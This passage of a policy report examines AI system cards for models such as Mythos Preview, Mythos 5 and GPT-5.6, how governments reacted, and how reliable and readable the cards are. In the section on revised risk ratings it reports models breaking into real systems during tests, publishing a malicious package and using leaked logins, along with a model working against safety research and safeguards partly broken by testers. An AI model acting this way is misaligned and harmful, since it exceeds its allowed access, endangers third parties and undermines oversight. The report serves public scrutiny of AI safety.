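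### Who came first, who held back and who was told

The table adds GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released to a small group of partners in late June 2026 and to the public on 9 July.

| Model | What stood out in the card | Release | Private contact with officials | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Deceiving a worker in a test | Immediate | Little on record | General talks about AI |
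| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Missing at launch, then brief | Immediate | AISI testing, date not given | Mild ministerial answer, then a parliamentarians' letter |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Blackmail in a fictional test | Immediate | American and British institutes tested it | None known |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Selected partners | Briefings across the US government | Meeting with bank chiefs; advice to banks in several countries |
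| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Advanced cyber skills, strong safeguards | Immediate | AISI tested its safeguards; talks with US officials not public | Mentions in wider assessments |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Safeguards hard but possible to break | Fable 5 to everyone | Government testing, then Amazon's warning | Export controls for 18 days |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | High cyber and biological capability | Small group first | OpenAI showed officials its plans | Request for a limited release |

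The government probably reacted more strongly to Mythos Preview than to GPT-5.5 in large part because Mythos Preview came first. Bessent and Powell had already told the banks to prepare for Mythos and similar models, and a second meeting within three weeks would have repeated the message. But novelty can't explain the June order. The government reacted more strongly to Mythos 5 than to Mythos Preview, although Anthropic's own measurements showed that Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking.

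Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview made its warning more believable, because the company was giving up revenue. It also gave officials time to prepare banks before such abilities spread. In June, however, the public release of Fable 5 prompted governments to act, so evidently they can respond to either withholding or releasing a model, though for opposite reasons.

Politics may have played a part. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since the Pentagon dispute, and Just Security noted speculation that the administration was singling the company out. Sacks denied any connection. An administration official gave a different reason, that no other model on the market exceeded the level of Mythos and any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which suggests that the concern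 went beyond one company. Anthropic had received an order rather than a request, but its model was already on sale, while OpenAI's had not yet launched.

Private contact has the strongest support of these explanations. A company had spoken directly to officials before each of the three American interventions in 2026. Anthropic told them about Mythos Preview, Amazon about Fable 5, and OpenAI about GPT-5.6. Contact alone is not enough, since government institutes also tested Claude Opus 4 and no intervention followed. Officials who are already worried may also ask for more briefings, so the contact may result from their worry rather than cause it. OpenAI's talks with American officials about GPT-5.5 are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lack of a briefing explains why no summons followed.

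The June card allows the most direct comparison between a published finding and a private one. Anyone could read in it on 9 June that British government testers had partly broken Fable 5's safeguards, but no government is known to have responded publicly. Jassy's private warning about a different jailbreak led to an order the next day. American officials may have already known about the British result and been uneasy, but they say the report from Jassy's company is what alarmed them.

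The US government made its decision about GPT-5.6 before outsiders could read the safety results in the system card. OpenAI writes in the card for the limited release that it had previewed the models' abilities to the government, which asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners. Officials made that request based on what OpenAI had told them privately.

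## Are the claims reliable enough to base policy on?

Officials can safely act on some claims in a system card, but others depend entirely on the developer's word. A benchmark score is fairly easy to check if the test is public and outsiders can use the model, but nobody outside the company can check a statement about its confidential research. Claims about Mythos Preview were hard to check because few outsiders had the model and Anthropic was withholding the details of most of the flaws it had found.

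### Tests that outsiders could repeat

Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview scored 0.83 on CyberGym, a public benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, with one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks. Another laboratory could run the same tasks to check the score if it had access to the model.

Even on a public benchmark, the developer's choices affect the score. Anthropic used only 35 of Cybench's 40 puzzles because of technical constraints. It also warns that some scores may differ from those it published before, because its earlier grading rejected some correct answers. Anyone who quoted the old scores may therefore have understated what the earlier models could do.

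Outsiders still had trouble testing new models in June. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that they could not test Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly. They could test Fable 5, but its safeguards interfered. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that an older model, Opus 4.8, answered in Fable 5's place on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Testers had to decide whether to measure Fable 5 alone or the mixture of models that customers would get.

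The Firefox test is harder to repeat because Anthropic built the test environment and graded the results. Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes that an earlier model had found in Firefox 147 and ran five trials from each group, 250 in total. To get full marks, the model had to escape the browser's limits on a web page's code and copy a secret file. Almost every success used the same two flaws, whichever crash the model had started from.

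The 250 trials are therefore good evidence that the model can pick out a serious weakness and reliably exploit it, but much weaker evidence of how many different weaknesses it could exploit. Including the version of the test without the two most-used flaws, Mythos Preview used four flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic repeated the test for its September card and reported 245 full exploits in 250 trials (98%) for Mythos 5.1 and 221 for Mythos 5. In the section on this test, Anthropic still says that the browser's main protections were missing, but it no longer mentions the two dominant flaws or gives results without them. A reader who saw only the September card could easily mistake 98% for a measure of how many kinds of flaw the model can exploit. The card also includes results from ExploitGym, a benchmark on which the model under test judges whether its own exploits used the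 intended flaw. The benchmark's developers checked such judgments against expert-reviewed cases, but an independent judge would be more convincing.

Outsiders can check claims about real flaws once suppliers have repaired those flaws. Mozilla's 423 fixes in one month are stronger evidence than a test score because Mozilla has no reason to repair flaws that do not exist. However, the total does not show how many of the flaws were dangerous or which ones Mythos found. Anthropic's larger claim of "thousands" of serious flaws was still mostly unconfirmed in July, when the company had disclosed only about 7% of its candidate flaws.

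### Evidence that Anthropic keeps confidential

The April card's claim about whether AI was already speeding up AI research is among its hardest to check. Governments care about this because faster progress would leave them less time to prepare for the next model. Anthropic combined many benchmarks into one index of its models' abilities and found that the index had recently risen 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the change in trend.

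Anthropic concluded that human researchers, not AI, made the advances behind this jump. It interviewed the people involved but calls their testimony "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly" because the details would reveal valuable research. It says it gave outside reviewers more information.

Anthropic also makes an argument that readers can partly follow. Its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, on average, as they would be with no AI at all. Anthropic estimates that this less than doubles the speed of research progress, since experiments also need computing power, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain about ten times larger. A simple formula shows what this implies:

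**progress multiplier = productivity multiplier ^ ε**

ε (epsilon) measures how strongly the rate of progress responds to researchers' productivity. If it takes a 40-fold productivity gain to double the rate of progress, ε is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. But if ε were 0.5, the same fourfold gain would double the rate of progress. Under Anthropic's safety framework, the risk counts as serious at that level. ε is the most important number here, but Anthropic does not give its estimate in this passage, so readers can't check it.

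In May, the research group METR (2026) used non-public material from Anthropic to review the part of the company's February Risk Report that covers automated research. Anthropic had rated the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 and weaker models in this area as very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating, and listed significant problems with the rigour of the argument. This does not show that the risk was high, but a regulator who accepted the rating would have relied on a conclusion that a well-informed reviewer considered poorly argued.

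METR's findings on Mythos 5.1, printed in Anthropic's September card, are closer to the company's own view. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It also suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated their fourfold productivity gain, which would strengthen the company's conclusion. However, METR relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It had ten working days with the model to run a few tests of its own, and it did not try to verify whether the model had crossed Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic also redacted many of its internal measures of research speed from the public version of its August Risk Report.

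Developers also influence what outside testers can publish. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, reports that OpenAI publishes excerpts from an outside tester's report but has the final say over what goes into its system cards. A card may therefore quote a tester's favourable comment accurately but leave out the tester's main reservation.

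A safeguard that works in tests gives no protection when it is switched off. In the April card, Anthropic's reassurance about known biological weapons relies partly on filters that block dangerous requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's August disclosure that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months without the filters. In a separate lapse, Mythos Preview ran without blocking filters for about two weeks through an access route that Anthropic did not know was open. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the model or reached customer data. Outsiders learned of both lapses from Anthropic's disclosures and could not have discovered either from the April card.

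### What the British tests added

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on hacking puzzles and two simulated networks. The model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could do before April 2025. One of the networks, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network, and a full attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full control. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

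Anthropic's card appears to describe the same test. It says the model "solved" a simulated corporate network that no other frontier model had completed, but it doesn't mention that the model failed seven of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The failures matter less if an attacker can try again, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But setting off security alerts carried no penalty in AISI's simulation, whereas a real bank's staff might notice the first failed attempt and block the rest.

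The second network, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial control system, and Mythos Preview at first failed to complete it. AISI explains that the model got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the network, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. In the card, Anthropic reports a failure on an industrial network but doesn't say where the model got stuck.

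That limit soon disappeared. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. Mythos Preview's rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, since two versions that each succeeded 45% of the time would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The first success on Cooling Tower is clearer evidence of progress. An official who still relied on the April card for the model's limits would have had outdated information, even though the model's name had not changed.

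AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving by measuring the longest tasks they can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the number of hours an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than that trend too.

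The direction is well supported, because METR's separate figures for software tasks give a similar rate of 4.2 months, but the exact speed is much less certain. AISI had timed human experts on little more than a third of its tasks and estimated the rest, and only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under a strict limit on how much text it could process, so the test was too easy to show the limit of its abilities. A cybersecurity agency can use these figures to justify preparing sooner, but not to predict the month when attackers will be able to break into well-defended banks.

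AISI's tests are independent but only a partial check on the April card, because they did not include a search for new flaws in operating systems or browsers. The institute plans to add monitoring and automated defences to future tests, which would make the results more relevant to bank supervisors.

### Problems in the cards themselves

Researchers without access to a model can still learn something by comparing what developers write. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, compared Anthropic's June card with four of the company's earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers wanted to judge how transparent and checkable the documents were, and did not test the models, according to Simula's summary, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

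Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's card. Some relied on in-house testing software or private methods, and others required very large amounts of computing or settings that the public version of the model does not offer. Simula says such practices are common across the industry. It credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, which happens when a model has seen test questions during training. It also says that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

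Simula's more serious criticism is that Anthropic gave little emphasis to declines in Mythos 5's safety, reporting them under a reassuring headline. The June card includes AISI's finding that the model was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research, meaning that it actively worked against attempts to test it. The card also shows weaker resistance to hidden malicious instructions and worse handling of self-harm risks. Simula's researchers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

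The sevenfold figure needs some caution because Simula's summary does not give the underlying rates, and a rise from 1% to 7% is very different from a rise from 10% to 70%. The criticism is still useful to officials, because someone who read only the headlines would come away with too favourable a picture, even though Anthropic published the bad results where a careful reader could find them.

One of Simula's complaints was out of date when it was published. Simula objected to the hidden limits on the model's help with building rival AI systems, but Anthropic had replaced those limits before the American export order, and Simula published its summary while the order was in force. In the revised card, Anthropic says the new safeguard passes such requests to an Opus model, as its other safeguards do.

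Other reviewers have looked at how much information the cards give about each test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three unusually detailed reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. All three had gaps, for example in the sample questions they showed and in their descriptions of how testers tried to get the best performance from the model. Readers need these details to judge whether a high score merely reflects easy questions and whether a low score understates what the model can do.

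Even full details of a test do not explain why the result means the model is safe. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this its main objection to reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It argues that the companies often publish strong scores on dangerous tasks, then conclude that the danger is acceptable without saying what score would have changed that conclusion. Anthropic's April card partly answers this objection for automated research by naming a threshold and describing the weaknesses that Anthropic thinks keep the model below it. But the final decision rests on what the card calls a "qualitative judgment" by one senior employee, whose reasons are hard to show to outsiders.

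Rankings of developers do not solve this problem either, because a high rank shows only that a company does better than its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which includes information sharing among the areas it grades, gives Anthropic the highest overall grade, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Yet Simula could not reproduce some of the main results in Anthropic's June card.

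### How "very low" became "low"

Anthropic has also had to revise a conclusion that many pages of its cards support. In its April alignment risk update, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from Mythos Preview's own misbehaviour as very low, though higher than for earlier models. It admitted errors in its safety work that it did not consider dangerous at this level of ability, but said the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models. In June it gave Mythos 5 the same rating.

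On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems three times during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a testing partner had set up the exercises wrongly. Five days later, AISI reported a further incident in its own tests, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after AISI had deliberately given it internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

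Anthropic raised its rating to "low" in its August Risk Report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited the recent incidents. But Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it had raised the rating because of greater uncertainty. The September card repeats the new rating and this explanation without giving a probability for either rating. A regulator can therefore tell that Anthropic had become less confident, but not by how much.

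In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a detailed assessment, it now thinks that the models explained away good evidence that the systems were real, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote. It was most worried by Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on a public site for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model entered a security company's database with login details that one of them leaked.

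The company also concedes that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Alignment is the subject of the June card's longest chapter. Even if that chapter describes the tests accurately, it may not predict what the model will do in untested situations. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted this way only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

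Outside questions were useful here. The office of US Representative Greg Casar published a follow-up letter complaining that Anthropic had not fully answered the question of whether it could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed some with internet access, and the company found a fourth incident in August while gathering records for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. METR is now investigating independently, with access to records and to employees who are free to share confidential information.

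In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed so much alarming material. But he doubted its argument that monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour, since it had discovered the break-ins only by searching old records after a similar incident at OpenAI. He also noted that Anthropic's oversight trust could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

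The revisions make Anthropic's factual disclosures more believable, because the company published findings that embarrassed it. Its overall ratings are now less useful to regulators, though, because the rating changed only after models had attacked real systems.

### Which decisions the claims can support

A system card can be strong enough evidence for a warning but too weak for an approval, because the proof an official needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If Anthropic exaggerated the danger in April, banks that improved their patching still gained something. But if a developer wrongly assures a government that a model is safe to sell, the harm may be irreversible.

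| Claim in a card | Who can check it | What it can support | What it cannot support alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a public benchmark | Anyone with the same model and settings | Choosing which models to test further | An estimate of real-world harm |
| Success in a simulated attack | Government or other outside testers | Advice to strengthen basic defences | A forecast of attacks on well-defended banks |
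| Flaws in real software | The suppliers that repair them | More staff and money for patching | A claim that every system is at risk |
| Strength of safeguards | Outside testers, for as long as they have access | A limited release with continued testing | Permanent approval for general sale |
| Causes of internal research gains | Reviewers with confidential access | A request for a briefing or an audit | A decision that no oversight is needed |
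| Overall risk rating | Reviewers with confidential access, in part | Questions about what would change the rating | A legal safety threshold |

To check the last two kinds of claim, a government needs its own testers or auditors with access to confidential records, as Illinois will require from 2028. Until then, officials can ask the developer for the number of attempts behind each success, the version of the model it tested and the results that got worse. AISI's two rounds of tests on Mythos Preview show why the version matters, and why any rule based on a model's failures requires repeating the test after each update.

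## Does a report of several hundred pages inform policymakers or overload them?

At two minutes a page, the Mythos Preview card takes about eight hours to read, but its seven pages on cybersecurity take less than fifteen minutes. So a finance official had time in April to read the part that mattered, if somebody pointed it out.

A long card gives specialists details they need and a short one would probably omit, such as the two flaws behind almost every successful attack on Firefox. It can also become useful months later. On page 57 of the April card, Anthropic admits that its automated behaviour tests "struggle to emulate" long sessions on networked computers, and so had not made clear how serious some early misbehaviour could be. When the company disclosed in July that its models had broken into real computer systems, readers could go back to the card and see that Anthropic had already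 acknowledged weaknesses in its testing.

But a minister who doesn't read as far as page 57 won't see an admission made there. Most officials learn about a card from the developer's launch post, a newspaper, a consultant or an AI-generated summary, so they see only the caveats that source includes. A summary can also be wrong, as the executive summary of Anthropic's June card was for sixteen days.

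### What happens when company reports get longer

Researchers know much more about long company reports than about long system cards. American listed companies must file an annual report called a 10-K, and share prices and trading records show how investors react to it.

In *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*, Loughran and McDonald measured readability by file size. The usual measure, the Fog Index, penalises long words, but most long words in a 10-K are ones readers know, like "company" and "management". Their sample had more than 66,000 filings, according to Quartz's *The fatter a company's annual report, the shakier its stock price*. After they controlled for other variables, companies with larger files had more volatile share prices after filing, bigger earnings surprises and more disagreement among analysts. Loughran and McDonald don't think the companies' complexity fully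 explains this. But a company in a messy situation may have both a long report and an unpredictable future, and statistical controls can only partly separate the effect of the report's length from that of the company's situation.

Less expert readers seem to give up first. *The Effects of Reporting Complexity on Small and Large Investor Trading* (Miller, 2010) found less trading around longer and less readable filings, mainly because small investors traded less. *Complexity Aversion when Seeking Alpha* (Umar, 2017) came closer to an experiment, using randomised data on headlines from an investment website. Headlines that were one standard deviation longer, a typical amount of variation, got 12% fewer views, and the effect was greater for less sophisticated investors. The paper also studied headlines on earnings announcements, using the length of each company's legal name to separate the effect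 of length from that of the news. Longer headlines reduced trading by 7% and left prices 0.15% short of a full reaction, a gap that closed within three months. These effects are small, but the longer headlines had only a few extra words.

Some reports may be long because managers want to hide something. *The information content of 10-K file size change* reports that the median 10-K more than doubled in length over a decade. It links growth in length that a company's business cannot explain to later share returns, and describes this link as broadly consistent with managers burying bad news. But changes in the length of the risk section, the part most like a system card, did not predict returns.

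However, a University of Alabama dissertation, *The long-term consequences of disclosure complexity on a firm's information environment*, found that outsiders were relatively well informed about companies with complex disclosures. The findings may differ partly because Loughran and McDonald looked at what happened after a filing, while the dissertation looked at the long run, when specialists have had time to work through the details.

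### How far this applies to officials

A supervisor reads a system card to decide whether to warn banks, not to value a share, and no market price shows whether the supervisor understood it. *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025) stresses that a readability measure is useful for a particular reader and task. Loughran and McDonald would not expect their own measure to work well even for press releases. Officials can also question a developer directly, as some did in April. But a 10-K has numbered sections that analysts know well, while developers can arrange a system card however they like.

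The finding most likely to apply to officials reading system cards is that less expert readers give up first. If it does apply, long cards are hardest on small authorities without AI specialists, which are also unlikely to get a private briefing. But none of these researchers tested how well a legislator, an aide or a bank supervisor understood a system card, so the size of any effect on officials is a guess.

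Making a card shorter or longer would not in itself make it more informative. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular model cards on the platform Hugging Face, 18 sampled cards averaged 1,129 words, more than twice the median for popular cards, but only 12 of them covered matters such as intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse.

### Letting an AI model read the card

An official who has one hour for a system card that takes eight hours to read may well ask a chatbot to summarise it. Early research on company reports was encouraging. *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024) describes work by Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, who used GPT-3.5 to summarise parts of annual reports and transcripts of investor calls and found the summaries more informative than the originals.

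Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, found that an AI model can locate a risk in a long document without that risk detectably affecting its judgement. They added a paragraph about a specific risk, such as a legal settlement, to filings by twelve American companies and asked AI models for an investment judgement. They then padded the filings with unrelated text, from 2,000 tokens up to 128,000, or roughly 300 pages. In the shortest version, the paragraph raised their main model's probability of selling the shares by 3.2 percentage points. Somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the effect became too small to distinguish from that of adding neutral text. Yet when asked about the risk directly, the model still found it in all twelve of the longest filings.

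The same thing happened with real risk disclosures in twenty complete annual reports. More capable models did better, but the largest open-weight model still showed a 3.4-point effect at full length.

An official who asks a chatbot whether Mythos Preview failed any tests will therefore probably get the right answer. If the official uploads the whole system card and asks how worried banks should be, the chatbot may give those failures no weight. The usual shortcut, summarising a document in chunks and then judging from the notes, was even worse. It removed the paragraph's effect even in the shortest filings, because the notes left out the risk. Restating the key facts in a structured form just before asking for the judgement raised the effect to 8.5 points in the longest filings. With a system card, the official would first ask for a list of failed tests, numbers of attempts and missing defences,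 and then ask for an opinion.

Liu and Liu tested AI models rather than people, but they cite an experiment by Croom in which using an AI assistant raised human investors' confidence in what they knew by more than it improved their judgement.

### What financial authorities can cope with

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives the broadest figures on authorities' capacity. It appeared three weeks after the Mythos Preview card. The centre prepared it with the BIS, the IMF and other institutions, and surveyed 352 financial institutions and fintechs, 146 AI vendors and 130 central banks and other authorities.

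| Survey measure | Financial firms | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced use of AI | 40% | 20% |
| Use no foundation models, the general-purpose kind that system cards describe | – | 24% |
| Name lack of AI training as a constraint | – | 48% |
| Collect data on firms' adoption of AI | – | 24% |
| Collect data on AI-related cyber risks and defences | – | 13% |

Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic's Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) presented the results as a reason to doubt that authorities could deal with such models, but the data don't justify that conclusion. The centre collected the answers between October 2025 and January 2026, before Anthropic had announced Mythos, and it asked about adopting AI, not about understanding safety reports. Whether a central bank bans chatbots or uses AI to sort complaints doesn't show whether it employs excellent security engineers.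 The authorities volunteered to take part and assessed themselves. Only two of them were from North America, so the survey provides almost no evidence about the officials who summoned the American bank chiefs.

The figures on data collection are more worrying, because only 13% of authorities were collecting information about banks' own defences. Even a supervisor who understands every page of a card needs that information to judge which banks are exposed. A third of authorities in rich countries reported advanced use of AI, compared with a tenth in emerging and developing economies. Harish Natarajan of the World Bank said when the report came out that authorities in those economies often lack the necessary data and skills. Authorities know they have a problem, since 79% called investment in supervisory tools, skills and test environments a priority.

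Policymakers are also short of time. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who work with AI test results, some of them in policy. All the policy interviewees said that people in their field need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical results. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this is, but finance ministries probably don't have more time.

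### Seven pages in five sentences

The cyber section of the Mythos Preview card has roughly 1,700 words. A summary for a bank supervisor, dated 8 April 2026, could read as follows:

1. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, with little human help, found previously unknown flaws in both open-source and closed-source software and in many cases wrote working attacks, though most of the details are in a separate technical post.
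2. An early version also completed an attack on a simulated company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but such test networks lack many normal defences, so this does not show that the model could break into a well-defended bank.
3. It failed on a simulated industrial network and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sealed environment, but the testers limited how much text it could process, so it may be able to do more than these results suggest.
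4. Its successful attacks on the Firefox browser almost all used two flaws that now have fixes, and the test left out some of the browser's main protections, so the success rate is not the chance of a successful attack on a bank.
5. Only vetted partners have the model, and Anthropic monitors them for misuse without automatically blocking suspicious requests, but this section reports no tests on banking systems and gives no overall rating of cyber risk.

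The summary states each finding and its main caveat in the same sentence, so an official who copies the finding into a briefing also copies the caveat. It omits the Cybench and CyberGym scores, which would be of little use to a supervisor.

Other choices are easier to dispute. The fourth sentence may sound too reassuring because it leaves out that the model still beat its predecessors without the two Firefox flaws. A developer, a bank lobbyist and a security company could each write five accurate sentences that leave a different impression. That is a good reason to keep the long card, where readers can check what a summary leaves out.

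The summary would also need an expiry date, since a newer version of the model later completed an industrial network in AISI's tests.

### Would the proposed formats help?

Brooks, Huang and Mace, in *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, want developers to publish short, plain-language cards for policymakers. They suggest six headings:

- why the developer made the model;
- where its data came from;
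- how well it performs;
- its known limitations, risks or biases;
- its likely effects on society;
- how it compares with foreign competitors.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write a template, government agencies would adapt it, and companies would use it voluntarily in return for public recognition.

Most of the five sentences would have to go under "limitations, risks or biases". The template has no separate heading for safeguards, outside tests or who can use the model. However, its headings are only a minimum, and a bank regulator could add others.

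The proposal's example also shows how simplification can go wrong. Brooks and colleagues rewrite extracts from Meta's card for Llama 3.1, a language model. Their version is easier to read, but it mostly explains how language models work in general and leaves out the amount of training data. It also adds a claim that isn't in the quoted extracts, that humans do not manually monitor the basic training. A supervisor would learn little from it about how Llama 3.1 differs from other models.

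A 2023 study found child abuse material in an image dataset. The card for a popular model trained on that dataset included a warning about "disturbing content" but not the study's finding, an omission that a shorter card would not have fixed.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, was more concerned with whether readers could compare disclosures. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024) points out that Meta gave a detailed breakdown of training data for its first LLaMA model but much less for the second. When each developer decides what to disclose, readers cannot easily tell whether a company is hiding missing information or does not have it. The agency recommends publishing the same information at several levels of detail, for readers from the general public to research experts. In a comment to the agency, researchers at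 Berkeley called long cards "incredibly important" but said they were not serving users or affected communities.

Layering would suit system cards well. A supervisor could start with a page like the one above and follow references to the full tests, and a common order of topics would make it easier to compare Anthropic's model with OpenAI's. NTIA also suggests that the government could make disclosures easier to find, as it does for company filings through the public EDGAR database. A similar archive of system cards could keep every corrected version, so that readers could see when a developer had changed a risk rating after publication.

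Loughran and McDonald want companies to write more concisely but reject a simple page limit. That seems right for system cards too, since a developer could meet a page limit by cutting the caveats.

Reuel and colleagues have built a machine-readable system that gathers published test results into one database and shows them either in technical detail or in plain language. If the test settings are missing, for example, the plain version includes a note that nobody has documented how testers prompted the model. The database covers 5,816 models and about 100,000 results. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lack at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. When several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about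 half the time.

A supervisor could use this to see quickly whether anyone except the developer had confirmed a score. But the system is built around benchmarks, and only the second, third and fourth of the five sentences describe structured tests. The discovery of unknown flaws in real software, which alarmed finance officials most, is hard to record in a table of scores.

Reuel and colleagues report generally positive feedback from their interviewees but have not yet systematically tested how well people can use the system. Other new formats have had small trials with people who build or check AI systems. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) describes a pilot study in which practitioners compared how easy different formats were to understand. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) describes consultations with developers and compliance experts, one of whom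 wanted to see the AI system's risk level and how it was determined, as a bank supervisor probably would too.

Outside experts can also write the summary, without waiting for a new standard. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence on Mythos Preview, including the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of tests. Epoch AI had less reason than Anthropic to promote the model, and it could draw on evidence that emerged after the card. But it published on 11 June, nine weeks after the card, and by then Singapore and Britain had told their banks what to do.

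## Do developers write system cards to influence policy?

Developers write system cards partly to influence policy, and they say so themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they publish test results partly to help the public understand AI, and Anthropic has also said it wants to inform regulation. Critics go further and accuse companies of exaggerating danger to sell products, raise their own value or get rules that suit them. There is stronger evidence of this in launch announcements than in system cards.

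### The case that alarm is advertising

An essay published by ScheerPost (2026) argues that AI companies can talk about how dangerous their products are because they are selling a story about revolutionary power. According to the essay, a product that might wreck the world sounds more valuable than one that makes life slightly easier. It contrasts these companies with Ford, whose head does not give speeches about how many more people a new pickup truck will kill.

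Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to the way Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. She said this served the company's "safety first" image, but "it simply obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims". She also noted that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated security tools or said how often the model reported flaws that were not real. But Henry Ajder, another specialist quoted in the same article, found Anthropic's claims substantial.

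Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, was less hostile than people who cite him sometimes suggest. He bet in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that "It's probably not as bad as they say", but he credited Anthropic with "some admirable restraint". The remarks about hype and marketing in his post come from unnamed friends. His main complaint was that without government oversight "we are entirely at the mercy of individual CEOs", so he wants the regulation that Anthropic is accused of seeking.

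Critics see a more specific motive in the share sale. *Against Credulous AI Hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says readers should treat model releases and their accompanying documents as advertising for customers and investors. It suggests that Anthropic may have published its claims about Mythos Preview without releasing the model because the model was not ready to sell and the company wanted excitement before going public.

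In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to control, for instance by burdening smaller rivals. Sacks was responding to an essay by Anthropic's Jack Clark, not to a system card.

The economics behind the charge are sound, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If the law obliged every developer to spend $5 million on a safety report, that would be 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales but 0.8% for one with $600 million. But SB 53 doesn't require a long card, and a short report costs far less than $5 million. Amodei replied to Sacks that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53 was aimed at companies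 with more than $500 million in revenue. His reply addresses the complaint about start-ups better than one about mid-sized competitors.

Capture also seems a poor description of what happened in June, when the government took Anthropic's best product off the market for 18 days. If a company tells officials for years that its technology is dangerous, they may come to believe it when that hurts the company. Anthropic could have misjudged this risk, so the outcome isn't evidence of what it intended.

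### What developers say they are doing

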